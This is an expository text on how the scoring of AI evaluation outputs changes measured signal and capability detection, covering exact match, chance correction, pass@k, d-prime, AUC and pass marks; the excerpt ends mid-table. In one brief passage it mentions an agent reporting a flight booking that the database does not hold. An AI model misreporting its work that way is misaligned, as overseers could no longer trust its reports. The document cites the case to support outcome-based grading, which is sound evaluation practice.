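# How the scoring of model outputs changes measured signal and the detection of capabilities

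## From raw output to reported score

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, collects its outputs and turns them into a score. The raw outputs may be token probabilities, text, actions in a computer system, or programs whose running time is measured. An output transformation is anything the evaluator does to the raw outputs to produce the published score, such as taking a logarithm, marking an answer right or wrong, correcting for guessing, or averaging.

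These steps affect what an evaluation can detect. The signal is the difference an evaluator wants to find, either between two models or between a model and a baseline. Noise is variation in the score that would occur without that difference. It can come from the choice of questions, the luck of a single attempt, the random seed of a training run, or the choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). A step can enlarge or shrink the signal and the noise by different amounts, so it can determine whether the evaluation detects a capability.

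The field has not settled its vocabulary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "test item" for a single question or problem and "trial" for a single attempt at it. This section uses the plainer words "item" and "attempt".

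### One question through the whole chain

A test item might read "What is 47 + 86?", list the options 123, 133, 134 and 143, and require only the number as the answer. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If each digit is one token, the model might assign 0.9 to "1" as the first digit of the answer, then 0.8 to "3" as the second and 0.7 to "3" as the third. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, ignoring the token that ends the reply.

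Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product for a long answer becomes extremely small. The log-probabilities of the three digits are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.357. They sum to −0.685, and raising e to that power gives 0.504 again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out this calculation in full in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They develop the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running such tests.

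The evaluator has to choose how to generate text from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and here yields 133 each time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so it yields 133 in about half of all attempts. Suppose one sampled attempt reads "The answer is 134." A short program extracts the number and compares it with the stored answer. Under exact match, which gives 1 for an identical string and 0 for anything else, this attempt gets 0. If the program skipped extraction and compared the full sentence "The answer is 133." with the string "133", a correct sum would also get 0. Biderman and colleagues point out that without seeing the extraction code, a reader can hardly separate a model's correctness from its compliance with the expected format.

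That 0 or 1 is the item score, the score for one question or attempt before any averaging. Exact match is a thresholded score because it records only whether the answer reached a set level. A graded score has more than two levels. For example, the wrong answer 134 has two of its three digits right, so a rule with partial credit could give it 0.67.

The evaluator can also score the item without having the model write anything. The harness computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. Let the model give 0.504 to 133, 0.180 to 134, 0.076 to 123 and 0.040 to 143, with the remaining 0.20 spread over replies that are not on the list. The option 133 comes out on top, and the item score is 1. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale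 Remained Elusive?*, break this procedure into steps:

- the log-probability of the correct option (−0.685);
- its probability (0.504);
- its share of the probability on the four listed options (0.504 / 0.80 = 0.63);
- right or wrong (1).

Converting the log probability of −0.685 to a probability of 0.504 changes only the scale. The share of 0.63 also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a second model gave 133 a probability of only 0.40 and the three wrong options a total of 0.05, its share would be 0.89. The final step records only which option had the highest probability. If a model's probability for 133 rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training while 134 stays at 0.31, the item score remains 0.

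When options differ in length, evaluators must also choose whether to divide each option's summed log-probability by its number of tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so raw sums favour short options. Suppose a wrong option has one token with probability 0.30, and the right one has three tokens with probability 0.60 each. The sums are −1.20 and −1.53, so the wrong option is selected. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.20 and −0.51, so the right option is selected and the item score changes from 0 to 1, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

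The next step is to average the item scores. If the arithmetic test has 200 items and the model gets 124 right, its accuracy is 62%, the mean of 200 zeros and ones. How good that is depends on the chance level, the expected score of a system without the capability. With four options, random choice gets 25% on average, or 50 items. Chance level is easy to confuse with the floor, the region where nearly all item scores are at their lowest value, as when a model gets 3 of 200 items right. The ceiling is the opposite region, as when a model gets 197 right. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores well above the floor without showing any ability. If the same sums had no answer options, guessing would score close to zero, so the chance level would be near the floor.

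Evaluators often normalise accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. The formula is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is accuracy and c is the chance level. An accuracy of 0.62 with a chance level of 0.25 becomes (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.493. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also replaces negative results with 0, so at the same chance level, models with 10% and 25% accuracy both score 0.

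A published number frequently covers more than one test. Suppose that the same model also took 50 word problems, again with four options, and got 17 right, which is 34%, or 12% after correction for chance. A headline figure for its "mathematics" could then be any of these:

| What the evaluator reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the arithmetic test | 62.0% |
| Arithmetic, corrected for chance | 49.3% |
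| Correct answers over all 250 items | 56.4% |
| Mean of the two tests' accuracies | 48.0% |
| Mean of the two corrected scores | 30.7% |

The model's answers are the same throughout. The first two figures use only the 200 arithmetic answers, and the other three use all 250.

Scoring an agent follows the same chain but starts with more material. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that turns its text into actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a grader that checks only the final message and one that queries the database can give different scores. Many agent tasks also have several checks. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026),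 in *Messier*, distinguish rules that require every check to pass from rules that compare a summary of the checks with a threshold. An attempt that passes four checks out of five gets 0 under the all-pass rule and 1 under a rule that requires a mean of at least 0.75. Readers can't tell from that 0 that four checks passed, so Krsteski and colleagues store the individual results with the final score wherever they have them.

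### What a transformation does to order

Much of a transformation's effect on a comparison depends on whether it preserves the order of values from worse to better. A monotone transformation never puts a worse value above a better one, and a strictly monotone transformation also never creates ties. The logarithm of a runtime is strictly monotone. Programs that take 10, 20 and 200 seconds have base-10 logarithms of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.3. The ranking stays the same and anyone can recover the original times, but the relative sizes of the gaps change. The second gap is 18 times as large as the first in seconds, but only a little over three times as large in logarithms.

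A pass mark is weakly monotone: it preserves the order of scores but can create ties. With a pass mark of 60%, scores of 59%, 61% and 95% become fail, pass and pass. The two-point gap becomes the difference between fail and pass, while the 34-point gap disappears. The correction for chance is strictly monotone unless negative results are set to 0, which ties all scores below chance and makes the correction only weakly monotone.

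The absolute distance between accuracy and chance is non-monotone in accuracy, so a higher accuracy can receive a lower value. On a four-option test, accuracies of 5%, 25% and 40% lie 20, 0 and 15 points from chance, so the model with 5% ranks above the model with 40%. This makes the figure useless as a measure of how well a model does arithmetic, but an evaluator may still have good reason to compute it. On a long test, random guessing almost never gives a score as low as 5%, so such a score points to something systematic, perhaps a faulty answer key or a model that recognises the right answers and avoids them.

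These definitions apply to single values, not averages. A transformation that preserves the order of item scores can still change which of two models has the higher mean.

### Changing the outputs and changing the score

A score can change because the model changed, or because an evaluator ran the same model differently or scored the same outputs by a different rule. In the arithmetic example, further training might change the model by raising the probability of each correct digit to 0.95. An evaluator could instead change how the model runs by adding a worked example to the prompt, supplying a calculator, switching from sampling to greedy decoding, or moving the agent to another scaffold, all of which produce new outputs. Accepting "one hundred and thirty-three" as a match for 133 changes only the scoring.

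The subject here is scoring, with outputs held fixed. A change counts as a scoring change if the evaluator can make it from stored files, without running the tested model again. Applying a new rule to stored outputs is called re-scoring. Grading by a language model is also part of scoring, even though the grader may mark the same answer differently on two occasions.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the same distinction between generating outputs and evaluating them. Scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same for all models in a comparison. Prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt poorly suited to a model gives little information about what that model could do.

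Ranking options by probability requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not supply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, therefore uses log-probabilities for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones. A score gap between an open and a closed model on such a test reflects differences in both the models and the scoring method, and re-scoring can separate them only if someone stored both kinds of output. Stored output also limits the scoring of repeated attempts. An evaluator with ten stored attempts per item can compute the best of five, but not the best of fifty.

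### What the score has to support

People use scores to support different claims. They may claim that a capability exists (the model can do the task at all), that it is reliable (the model does the task nearly every time), or that one model has more of it than another.

Anthropic describes two ways of combining results from repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. The 98% figure is good evidence that the agent can do the task, but it would badly mislead a company that needs the task done every time. A second agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 73%. The two agents differ by less than 2 points on pass@3 but by 31 points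 on pass^3. Whether a scoring rule is suitable or sensitive therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

An evaluator first decides what would count as detecting the capability, using measures from signal detection theory such as d-prime and AUC. The evaluator can then use the mathematics of monotone transformations to predict how a proposed score will change signal and noise, and look for scoring steps that reverse order, where that prediction fails. The next step is to measure signal and noise on the actual benchmark. The evaluator needs those measurements to judge whether a sudden jump in performance comes from the score, and to look for a capability in a model that fails almost every attempt. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines the first possibility, which is central to the dispute over emergent abilities.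 The evaluator then re-scores the stored runs under other rules to test how far a conclusion depends on the rule, and should publish the result with enough detail for someone else to repeat the exercise.

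## Decide what counts as detecting a capability

An evaluator who judges from a score whether a model has a capability can credit a model that lacks it but scored well by luck, or miss it in a model that has it but scored badly. Signal detection theory describes both errors mathematically. Engineers developed the theory in the 1940s and early 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, and psychologists soon used it to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory's major contribution to psychology as separating how well an observer can tell two situations apart from how readily the observer says yes. Evaluators need the same separation, because a high detection rate can come from a good test or from a low pass mark.

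### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a typical perception experiment, a listener hears noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and reports whether there was a tone. In a capability evaluation, the evaluator corresponds to the listener, the capability to the tone, and the model's score to what the listener hears.

The evaluator starts with the distributions of scores to expect from models without the capability and from models with it. Suppose a test has 40 independent questions with four options each. A model without the capability guesses, so it averages 10 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2.7. A model with a weak form of the capability might have a 35% chance of answering each question correctly, so it would average 14 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.0. These standard deviations include only the variation from luck on individual questions.

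The evaluator then picks a criterion, the score at which to declare the capability present. With a criterion of 13 correct answers, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Evaluator declares it present | Evaluator does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | Hit: 69% | Miss: 31% |
| Model lacks the capability | False alarm: 18% | Correct rejection: 82% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate contain everything in the table.

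The two distributions depend on the claim. Guessing may be the right baseline for a claim that a capability exists. To claim that one model is better than another, the evaluator needs to compare the observed score gap with the gaps that would appear between two equally capable models, and check whether it is unusually large.

### D-prime, the ROC curve and AUC

Moving the criterion changes both rates in the same direction. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms and also fewer hits:

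| Correct answers required | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 88% | 42% | 1.38 |
| 13 | 69% | 18% | 1.40 |
| 15 | 43% | 5% | 1.42 |
| 17 | 20% | 1% | 1.44 |

The values in the last column hardly change, and a short derivation shows why. We assume that both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, and we measure scores in units of that standard deviation, with zero at the mean of the models without the capability. The mean of the models with the capability is then d′ (d-prime), the distance between the distributions.

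Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a criterion at c, the false-alarm rate is F = Φ(−c) and the hit rate is H = Φ(d′ − c). Let z( ) be the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a position on the axis. Then z(F) = −c and z(H) = d′ − c, and subtracting one from the other removes c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For the criterion of 13 correct answers, this is 0.48 − (−0.92) = 1.40. Dividing the difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation gives nearly the same figure, 4 / 2.88 = 1.39. The values in the table drift slightly because the two distributions are only roughly normal and have slightly different standard deviations.

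The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. A useless test gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A better test gives a curve that bends towards the upper left corner, where the test detects every capable model and gives no false alarms.

AUC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen model with the capability outscores a randomly chosen model without it, counting ties as half. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each small step in the criterion. The height of a strip is the share of capable models that score right at that criterion. Its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge, is the share of incapable models that score below that criterion. Height times length is the probability that a capable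 model scores at this level and an incapable one scores lower. Adding up the strips gives the total probability that the capable model scores higher.

If the distributions are normal with equal spread, the difference between two such draws has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so AUC = Φ(d′/√2). A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and the 40-question test has an AUC of about 0.84.

D-prime is more fragile than AUC. Stanislaw and Todorov note that it is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. The second assumption often fails. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) describes a case with unequal spreads in which d-prime falls from about 2.7 at one end of a single ROC curve to about 1.3 at the other. Two evaluators using the same test with different criteria could report values that differ by a factor of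 two. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't reveal this variation, but an evaluator who keeps the graded scores can try several criteria and check whether d-prime stays constant.

### What survives a change of scale

A strictly increasing transformation of the score, such as a logarithm, does not change the ROC curve or AUC. Let g be such a transformation, and suppose the evaluator declares the capability present when the score x exceeds c.

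1. Since g keeps the order of scores and creates no ties, x exceeds c exactly when g(x) exceeds g(c).
2. The criterion g(c) on the new scale therefore selects the same models as c did on the old scale, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. Every point on the old curve is also on the new one.
3. Any criterion on the new scale selects all the scores above some point on the old scale, so the new curve has no extra points.
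4. The curves are identical, and so are the areas under them.

*The Contrast Order* (Hyun, Beuret and Dahl, 2026) proves an equivalent result for ultrasound images. Its index is the probability that one region is brighter than another minus the probability that it is darker, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. The paper also shows that the result fails when a transformation creates ties. Translated to an evaluation, its counterexample compares a steady agent that always completes two of three steps with an erratic agent that completes one step half the time and all three the other half. Each outscores the other equally often, so the AUC is 0.5. Recording only whether an agent completed at least two steps gives an AUC of 0.75 in favor of the steady agent, while recording only whether it completed all three gives 0.75 in favor of the erratic agent.

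The proof applies to the final score that the evaluator uses to make the decision, not to item scores that the evaluator transforms before averaging.

D-prime has no such protection when the evaluator computes it from means and standard deviations. Let scores be normal with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1. Now exponentiate every score, which is what happens when an evaluator converts log-probabilities to probabilities or log-runtimes to seconds:

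| | Original scores | Exponentiated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without the capability | 0 | 1.65 |
| Mean with the capability | 1 | 4.48 |
| Standard deviation without | 1 | 2.16 |
| Standard deviation with | 1 | 5.87 |
| Mean difference / pooled standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Mean difference / standard deviation without | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Exponentiating the scores changes the measured separation but not how well an evaluator can detect the capability. It stretches high scores far more than low ones, so it increases both the gap between the means and the spread of the capable models. The pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two variances, rises to 4.43. Dividing the gap of 2.83 by it gives 0.64, about a third less than before. Dividing by the baseline's standard deviation alone, which Swets describes as an early way of handling unequal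 spreads, gives 1.31, about a third more than before. Detection is unchanged because a criterion of 0.5 on the old scale becomes 1.65 on the new one, with 69% hits and 31% false alarms on both. Putting these rates into z(H) − z(F) still gives a d-prime of 1.

### The best decision variable, and what processing cannot add

Evaluators also choose which number to compute from the raw outputs. The best choice is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an output from a model with the capability divided by its probability from a model without it. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, a cut-off on this ratio gives the highest hit rate. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) proved this, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

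The reason is that each output the evaluator accepts as evidence of the capability adds to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If there is a limit on false alarms, the evaluator should first accept the outputs with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the amount an output adds to the hit rate divided by the amount it adds to the false-alarm rate.

A test with two independent questions shows the gain. Models with the capability answer the easy question correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for models without it, and the hard question 25% of the time, compared with 5%.

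| Correct answers | Without the capability | With it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5% | 15% | 6.0 |
| Hard question only | 2.5% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Easy question only | 47.5% | 45% | 0.95 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 30% | 0.63 |

Suppose the evaluator will tolerate 5% false alarms. An evaluator who uses the likelihood ratio accepts every model that gets the hard question right, which catches 25% of the capable models. An evaluator who only counts correct answers can't distinguish the two middle rows, because both have one correct answer out of two. Accepting the models with two correct answers uses half of the allowed false alarms, so this evaluator uses the other half to accept a random selection of the models with one correct answer. In total, this catches only 18% of the capable models.

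For normal distributions of equal spread, Landy shows that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′x − d′²/2. This increases with the score x, so the best rule is a simple cutoff on the score. With other distributions, a higher score can be weaker evidence. Evaluators seldom know the probability of a whole transcript under either hypothesis, so they use the likelihood ratio as a standard for judging simpler scores. *Theory of signal detectability* explains that in the classical theory the likelihood ratio is optimal "for a fixed observation procedure". That procedure includes the prompt, so the likelihood ratio is the best rule for the outputs already collected but doesn't correct for a badly chosen prompt.

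Scoring an output cannot add information about the capability. Any decision based on the score could also be made from the raw output by computing the score first. The best decision rule for raw outputs is therefore at least as good as the best one for scores.

The data-processing inequality from information theory generalizes this result. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the evaluator computes the score from the output alone, the score can't have more mutual information with the capability than the output does. In the two-question example, if half of all models have the capability, the full pattern of answers carries 0.068 bits about it, and the count of correct answers carries 0.051, a quarter less. Hyun and colleagues point out that a transformation loses no information if it gives every value its own new value, but rounding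 a range of values to a single number can lose some.

Processing may still make information easier to use. For a test that compares means, the standardised difference is 0.64 on the exponentiated scores, and taking logarithms restores it to 1. A program that extracts the final answer from a long transcript adds no information, but it makes exact match possible. An answer key also fits the rule, since it helps the evaluator read the output and contains no information about the model. However, a grader who knows which company built the model may mark by reputation, and the score then includes information that did not come from the output.

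### How costs set the criterion

A better test improves the trade-off between hits and false alarms, but someone still has to choose a point on the curve. The choice depends on how common the capability is and how much each error costs. Landy derives the rule that minimises the expected loss. In terms of costs, the evaluator should declare the capability present when the likelihood ratio exceeds

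β = (P(absent) / P(present)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For normal distributions of equal spread, this puts the criterion at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the baseline mean.

Suppose that one model in ten has the capability in question. In a screen for a dangerous capability, such as help with building a weapon, a miss might cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, which makes β = 9/50 = 0.18. A company that wants to announce progress might judge a false claim five times as costly as an overlooked improvement, which makes β = 9 × 5 = 45. The same tests then call for very different criteria:

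| Purpose | d-prime of the test | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for danger | 1 | −1.21 | 99% | 89% |
| Screen for danger | 3 | 0.93 | 98% | 18% |
| Claim of progress | 1 | 4.31 | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| Claim of progress | 3 | 2.77 | 59% | 0.3% |

With a d-prime of 1, the best policy is to nearly ignore the test, treating almost every model as dangerous and almost never claiming progress. With a d-prime of 3, both uses become practical, although most of the models flagged by the screen would still be harmless. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and 159 of the 900 harmless ones. These false alarms are acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look. Landy makes the same point about airport baggage, where a false alarm means a more careful search and a miss may mean a bomb on a plane. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a two-stage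 procedure from medicine, in which radiologists examined all images with a lenient criterion and then re-examined the positive ones with a strict criterion.

Landy also reports that people tend to adjust their criterion too little when one outcome is rare or one error is especially harmful, which is a good reason for evaluators to work out the criterion before they see the scores. If they can't agree on how harmful each error is, they can fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and accept the hit rate that comes with it. On the 40-question test, keeping false alarms below 5% requires 16 correct answers, which gives a hit rate of 31%. The test then misses 69% of the models that have the capability, so an evaluator learns little from a negative result.

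### Where the comparison with perception strains

In a perception experiment, the researcher decides on each trial whether to play the tone, and can run hundreds of trials. Some AI research fits this pattern well because the model is the observer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a hit means that a model acts when it should, and a false alarm means that it acts when it should not. *GeoContext* (2026) asks models to confirm or reject claims about a location. Raw accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always answers no is right about every false claim. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes a similar point about assessing damaged buildings. If a benchmark contains many "Red" cases, a model that answers "Red" more readily can become more accurate without getting better at telling the cases apart. Researchers in these studies know the right answer to each question, so they can count hits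 and false alarms directly.

An evaluator who asks whether a model has a capability at all doesn't have such labels. A model that fails every question may lack the capability, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out, so no group of models is known to lack it. Evaluators can substitute a calculated guessing rate, older models, or models whose training left out the relevant material, but each is a different definition of absence. Mistakes in the labels also make a test look worse than it is. Suppose the true AUC is 0.76 and 20% of the supposedly incapable models have the capability. A capable model outscores those only half the time, so the measured AUC falls to 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.71.

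The number of models is usually small as well. With five models of each kind, four hits and no false alarms, the formula for d-prime gives no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction is to add half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to each total, which gives a d-prime of 2.1. With fifty models of each kind and the same rates of 80% and zero, the corrected d-prime is 3.2, so much of the result depends on the number of models. The correction hardly matters in a perception experiment. In Landy's example, which has 60 trials of each kind, 47 hits and 21 false alarms, it changes d-prime only from 1.17 to 1.15.

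Rates near 100% make d-prime hard to interpret even with plenty of trials. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model correctly identified all the word pairs it had generated. The models' d-prime scores therefore differed only because of false alarms on the other pairs, and the paper warns against reading this as a difference in sensitivity.

Test questions also depend on one another more than separate trials in a listening booth do. Suppose the 40 questions are about eight passages, with five questions per passage, and answers about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5 in models of both kinds. The variance of the total score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent questions. The average scores stay at 10 and 14, but d-prime falls from 1.39 to 0.80. With the criterion still at 13 correct answers, the false-alarm rate rises from 18% to about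 30%.

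## Predict what a monotone transformation does to signal and noise

An evaluator can roughly predict how a scoring rule will affect signal and noise before running any tests. The effect depends mainly on whether the transformation comes before or after averaging.

### Transforming the final average

Suppose a model's average score is m, noise gives that average a standard deviation of s, and a second model's average is higher by a small amount δ. The signal-to-noise ratio is δ / s. If we apply a smooth function g to both averages, g is nearly a straight line with slope g′(m) over a short stretch around m. The difference becomes about g′(m) × δ and the noise about g′(m) × s, so the slope cancels and the ratio is still about δ / s.

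Take a test with 2,000 questions on which two models have true accuracies of 63% and 65%. The noise is luck on individual questions.

| Score | Weaker model | Better model | Difference | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.0200 | 0.0107 | 1.86 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | −0.462 | −0.431 | 0.0313 | 0.0168 | 1.86 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.532 | 0.619 | 0.0868 | 0.0466 | 1.86 |
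| Accuracy to the tenth power | 0.00985 | 0.01346 | 0.00361 | 0.00196 | 1.84 |

The better model scores 3% higher than the weaker one on plain accuracy and 37% higher on the tenth power of accuracy. A chart of the tenth powers would make this gap look much larger, but it would also make differences due to luck look larger.

The approximation holds only if the slope stays roughly constant over a distance of δ or s. Large tests help, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Near the floor, the approximation can fail entirely. A model with a true accuracy of 1% gets no answers right on 13% of 200-question tests, and the logarithm of a zero score is undefined. The approximation also doesn't apply to a pass mark on the average score, because a pass mark is a step function, with zero slope everywhere except at the jump. A strictly monotone transformation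 of the final score can change the signal-to-noise ratio, but it doesn't change the AUC.

### Transforming each item first

Individual item scores vary much more than averages do, so a transformation g that is nearly straight over the range of noise in an average may bend sharply over the range of item scores. If the second model scores δ higher on every item, the signal after transforming each score is about δ times the average slope of g over the items. The noise is the standard deviation of the transformed scores divided by the square root of the number of items. The transformation can change the signal and the noise by different factors.

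Suppose two models each write 100 programs, and the natural logarithm of the running time has a standard deviation of 1 for each model. The second model's programs take 35% longer, a shift of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The average logarithm has a noise of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.0. Converting this average back to seconds gives the geometric mean, and the ratio stays at 3.0. If the evaluator averages the seconds instead, the ratio is only 2.3, because a few very slow programs produce most of the variation. The evaluator would need about 1.7 times as many programs to get back to 3.0.

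### What a pass mark costs

Applying a pass mark to each item is the most drastic common transformation. Suppose the underlying quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an item passes if its value exceeds a mark t standard deviations from the mean. Let φ(t) be the height of the standard normal curve at t, and p the share of items that pass.

1. A small shift δ in the mean moves a strip of items across the mark, so the pass rate rises by δ × φ(t) / σ.
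2. A single pass or fail has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).
3. The ratio per item is therefore δφ(t) / (σ√(p(1 − p))), compared with δ / σ for the graded quantity.
4. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of items, so squaring the quotient of the two gives the share of the items' value that survives:

efficiency = φ(t)² / (p(1 − p))

| Distance of the mark from the mean | Items that pass | Efficiency | Items needed to match 100 graded ones |
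|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.015 | about 6,860 |

The same losses apply to marks below the mean, where 84%, 97.7% or 99.87% of items pass, so tests near the floor or ceiling are very poor at showing small differences. The calculation assumes that the graded quantity exists and measures the same ability. If the grader awards partial credit erratically, the graded score has extra noise and its advantage is smaller.

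Psychologists often split people into "high" and "low" groups at the median. Cohen calculated in 1983 that splitting one variable at the mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) puts the loss at about 36% for the usual test of a correlation. In its example, 50 people and a true correlation of 0.40 give an 84% chance of a significant result. A median split lowers that chance to 63%, the same as testing 32 people without the split. The squared correlation falls to 0.637 of its original value, which matches the 0.64 in the table.

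Splitting both variables, as an evaluator does when comparing "large" and "small" models on a pass/fail benchmark, weakens the measured correlation more than splitting one. The true correlation of 0.40 is then measured as 0.26, and the chance of a significant result falls to 45%. MacCallum and colleagues note that Cohen's formula for this case was slightly wrong. The error is negligible for weak correlations but matters for strong ones. A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.71, whereas Cohen's formula gives 0.57.

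A split can also strengthen a signal by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30, and in 2,430 of them the median split made the correlation stronger. With 300 people, this happened 434 times. So if a pass mark widens the gap between two models, that gives an evaluator little reason to think the pass mark is the better score. Splitting two correlated variables can also create a spurious effect. In another of their examples, one variable had no effect of its own in a regression but became significant (p = 0.02) after they split both at the median.

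Larger samples could make up for the loss, but medical researchers don't seem to add enough participants. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials, about two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials were larger on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, yet had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The comparison is only suggestive, since trials with yes-or-no outcomes may also study different treatments and diseases.

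### When compression helps

All these losses assume roughly normal data. For other distributions, the efficiency of a pass mark relative to the plain mean is σ²f(c)² / (p(1 − p)), where f(c) is the density of the items at the mark. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak in the middle and more extreme values than a normal one. With scale b, its variance is 2b² and its density at the median is 1/(2b), so a pass mark at the median has an efficiency of

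2b² × (1 / 4b²) / (1/4) = 2

Fifty pass/fail results are then as informative about a small difference as the mean of 100 graded values, because a few extreme items can move the mean a long way. Pass/fail scoring loses this advantage if the pass mark is far from the middle of the graded values. If a share p of the items pass, and p is at most one half, the efficiency of pass/fail scoring relative to the mean is 2p / (1 − p), which is below 1 when fewer than a third pass.

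Occasional errors can have the same effect on otherwise normally distributed data. If one item in a hundred has 30 times the usual standard deviation, perhaps because the timing software sometimes fails, the variance increases tenfold. A median split is then about six times as efficient as the mean.

For weak signals, the best transformation is ℓ(x) = −f′(x)/f(x), where f is the density of the noise. This is minus the derivative of log f, which statisticians call the score function (unrelated to test scores). Integration by parts shows that the average slope of any transformation g equals the covariance between g(x) and ℓ(x). Dividing by the standard deviation of g(x) gives the signal-to-noise ratio per unit of shift, which equals the correlation between g(x) and ℓ(x) times the standard deviation of ℓ(x). Only the correlation depends on g, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when g is ℓ, up to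 a change of units.

- For normal noise, ℓ(x) = x/σ², a straight line, so averaging the raw values is best.
- For Laplace noise, ℓ(x) is +1/b above the median and −1/b below it, so the median split is best.
- For Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance, ℓ(x) = 2x/(1 + x²). This rises up to x = 1 and then falls, so the best transformation isn't even monotone.

Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, trained a small neural network to find this transformation from recordings that contained only noise. They trained it to maximise linear Fisher information, which is the squared change in the mean divided by the variance. Transformations can raise this quantity, but never above the total information in the data. On readings from a magnetic sensor with occasional spikes, the network detected a weak periodic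 signal much better than using the untransformed values, and better than a sign function or a rule that cut off values beyond three standard deviations. Some of this gain came from dependence between successive readings, which a transformation of single values can't use.

An evaluator can get the equivalent of a noise-only recording by running one model repeatedly. This check matters most for running times and log-probabilities, because both can have long tails. If a model assigns a correct answer a probability of one in a trillion, that item adds −27.6 to a sum of log-probabilities, while a typical item may add −1. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce outliers of that size. The result also applies only to small differences. Zschetzsche and colleagues show that for large shifts the untransformed data can give the stronger test statistic, although such shifts are easy to detect with either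 version.

### How averaging can reverse a ranking

An item-level transformation can change which of two models scores higher, as well as how clearly they differ. Suppose model A succeeds in 90% of attempts at one task and never at another, while model B succeeds in 40% of attempts at both.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 0.50 | 0.99 |
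| Five successes in a row | 0.30 | 0.01 |

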